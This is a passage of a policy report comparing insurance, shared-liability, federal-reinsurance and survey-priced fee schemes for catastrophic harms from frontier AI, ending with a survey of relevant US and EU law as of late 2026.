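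His own proposal would require only the few companies that develop the most advanced models to insure, and only against named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. The limit would be about $2 billion or more. The insurer could not be a captive and would need a high rating for financial strength.

No such cover is on sale. People in the insurance industry told Trout that a few insurers might sell limits of a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit a year, and that nobody would sell limits much above $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form their own mutual insurer and, if they refuse, to threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint underwriting association like ANI, which would charge more. A mutual could borrow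 engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does. Owners of nuclear plants already have a mutual for damage to their own property.

A mutual could also return part of the high premium to its members. If five developers each paid 8% a year for a $2 billion limit, the mutual would collect $800 million a year. If it reserved 75% of that, as ANI does, it would have enough for a full claim within four years and $6 billion after ten, before interest. If each developer had a 0.1% yearly chance of a full claim, expected claims would be only $10 million a year, and the members would probably get most of the reserve back. At an insurer with outside shareholders, the shareholders would keep much of that money as a return on their capital. A disaster in the first year or two would exhaust the mutual's fund, so a new mutual would need a loan or a government guarantee.

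This design extends the insurer's time horizon more than the developer's. The fund would last for decades, but each premium would still cover only one year of risk, so a company would pay nothing in 2027 for a dangerous model it planned to release in 2032. The policy limit excludes even more of the risk. In the earlier example of disasters that cost at least $1 billion, a $2 billion policy pays about 14% of the average loss.

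### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the losses, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that protect policyholders when an insurer fails, which are funded by other insurers.

Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would approximate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. If a developer caused $50 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, four rivals with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would split the remaining $30 billion, owing $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion. Friedman expects companies to try to avoid such bills by auditing one another, sharing safety tools and perhaps forming mutual insurers, as large American law firms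 have done.

Nuclear power has a small version of this in the shared assessment, and after Three Mile Island the utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. That supports Friedman's argument, although the utilities also feared that a second accident could end public support for all of them.

Shared liability would make developers consider risks further ahead than any premium could. A developer would have to worry about what its rivals might build in ten years, and no insurer could reprice that exposure at renewal. But the developer would pay nothing until the disaster, so managers who expected to have left by then could ignore the risk, as the asbestos underwriters did. The formula would also measure size better than care, since two developers with the same computing power and revenue would owe the same share even if one tested its models far more thoroughly.

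The money might also be missing when victims needed it. A disaster large enough to bankrupt one developer would probably cut the value of the others. If they could not pay either, the government would have to rescue them or leave victims unpaid.

### Three tiers with federal reinsurance

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a structure closer to Price-Anderson. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophic losses. The proposal draws on precedents from nuclear power, terrorism, crop and flood insurance, and medical malpractice.

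Under the nuclear scheme, reactor owners share losses above $500 million, so each has a stake in preventing another's catastrophe. Stetler's pool would instead share the smaller, frequent losses and leave catastrophes to taxpayers, so AI developers would have less reason to watch one another for the most serious risks.

Whether this scheme lengthened the horizon would depend on the price of the federal reinsurance. If it were free, like the terrorism programme, nobody would pay for the tail risk in advance, but if the government charged for it, someone would have to estimate that risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government could demand security measures and premium contributions in return for a backstop. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

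### A fee set by a survey of experts

Trout's earlier paper proposes a scheme with no private insurer. Developers would pay the government a fee for every training run above a certain amount of computing power, and the government would cover disasters too large to insure. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities.

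Experts may have reasons to give dishonest answers, so Trout would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster within ten years, and also predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score is

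score = ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

If the experts predict that 25% will say yes and 40% do, each yes earns ln(40/25), or 0.47, and each no earns ln(60/75), or −0.22. Experts also earn points for accurate predictions. The rule works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that the risk is above 1% expects more yes answers than the whole group will predict, and so expects "yes" to score best. Each expert does best by answering honestly if enough of the others do too.

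A developer would still want a low fee, so Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, make sure that most respondents are independent, and fine collusion. He would spend part of the fees on safety research, through a formula that favours projects with many contributors. Under the standard version of the formula, five developers who each gave $1 million would bring a project's total to $25 million, while one developer who gave $5 million would attract no public money.

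The scoring rule rewards experts for honest forecasts, but honest forecasts can still be wrong. The 2026 panel may have been perfectly honest, yet its forecasts of AI progress were nearly out of date before its survey closed. Weil and Arnold think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, which is decided after the harm has happened, when the facts are clearer. Their objection to the tax is strongest for harms that a court could later trace and a company could pay for. Larger harms would go uncompensated under liability alone.

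This is the only one of the designs in which the price can reflect risks far in the future, because the government chooses the period the survey question covers. In the example of a $1 billion contract whose hazard grows by 15% a year, the expected loss is $1 million over one year and $102 million over twenty. A fee could be based on the longer period, and the government, unlike a private insurer, would not need to hold capital from the day of release. The agency would repeat the survey each year, but new answers would change the fees only for later training runs.

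The fee could even reflect the risk of extinction, since it would discourage dangerous training even if nobody would survive to claim compensation. But it would be extremely sensitive to small probabilities. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million for each of 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives a fee of $80 billion. A government that charged this much would in effect ban the training run, but if it capped the fee, the fee would no longer reflect the risk.

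| Design | What a developer pays before a disaster | How far ahead the payment looks | Losses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate with a mutual | A yearly premium, partly returned later | One year, though the fund lasts longer | Above about $2 billion |
| Shared residual liability | Nothing | No payment, but the threat lasts as long as the company does | Above what the whole industry can pay |
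| Three tiers | A yearly premium and pool contributions | One year, unless the government charges for longer | Those above any federal limit |
| Indemnity priced by survey | A fee for each training run | As far as the survey question does | None in principle |

### Objections and replies

An insurer can reduce its claims by preventing harm or by helping its customers avoid paying for it. Trout accepts that a monopoly insurer could be more inclined to do the second when a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts tend to judge reasonable care by industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry gains if standards stay low. It would make laggards catch up but might oppose raising standards for everyone. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, so the insurer can reduce claims only by reducing harm.

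He also doubts that insurers would lobby successfully against liability. He cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that they influenced major American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that courts often award more when a defendant is insured. The study is reassuring about general liability insurers, but a mutual owned by a few very rich AI companies would have more money and a narrower interest.

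Another worry is that private rules would displace public ones, leaving the government without experts of its own. Trout replies that the two often support each other. Insurers developed or backed some safety measures, such as airbags, and then lobbied to make them compulsory. The nuclear case suggests that private rules may need public ones. ANI uses a reactor's regulatory record when it sets prices, and the regulator has its own inspectors and a long history of incident reports. An AI insurer that started before any regulator had such a record would have much less information for setting prices.

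Premiums may also be little better than guesses. The nuclear insurers' estimate shows that a guess by people with money at stake can be useful, although reactors changed far more slowly than AI models do. Insurers that cannot estimate the probability of a disaster can still make safeguards a condition of cover, because they only need to know which safeguards work.

A backstop may encourage companies to take the risks it covers by limiting what they can lose. Friedman answers a similar objection to his scheme by making the responsible company spend everything it has before anyone else pays. He also points out that the present system already has this fault, since the public bears the cost of a disaster when the responsible company cannot pay. A cheap backstop would keep that fault and add a promise of public money. The best protection is a charge that rises with risk, which neither American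 programme has for its federal layer.

### The law at the end of 2026

No American federal law requires AI developers to insure against a catastrophe. California and New York laws on the most advanced models require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to buy insurance. Some laws require cover for particular uses of AI. California, for example, requires companies testing driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission left it out of its draft liability law and withdrew the draft in 2025.

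*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article from the AI policy news site Transformer, compares three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the most relevant to insurance because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Blocking a model can prevent harms that no insurer could pay for, but only if the regulator recognizes the danger in time.

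The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Harm would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers. If they released a model for anyone to download, they would remain strictly liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophic harm it caused.

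The institute's summary of the bill mentions no duty to insure, so a developer with few assets could leave most victims unpaid. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, which suits harms that take decades to appear. But the thresholds apply to a single event or any twelve-month period. A model that caused 60 deaths a year for ten years, 600 in total, would never meet the threshold for deaths.
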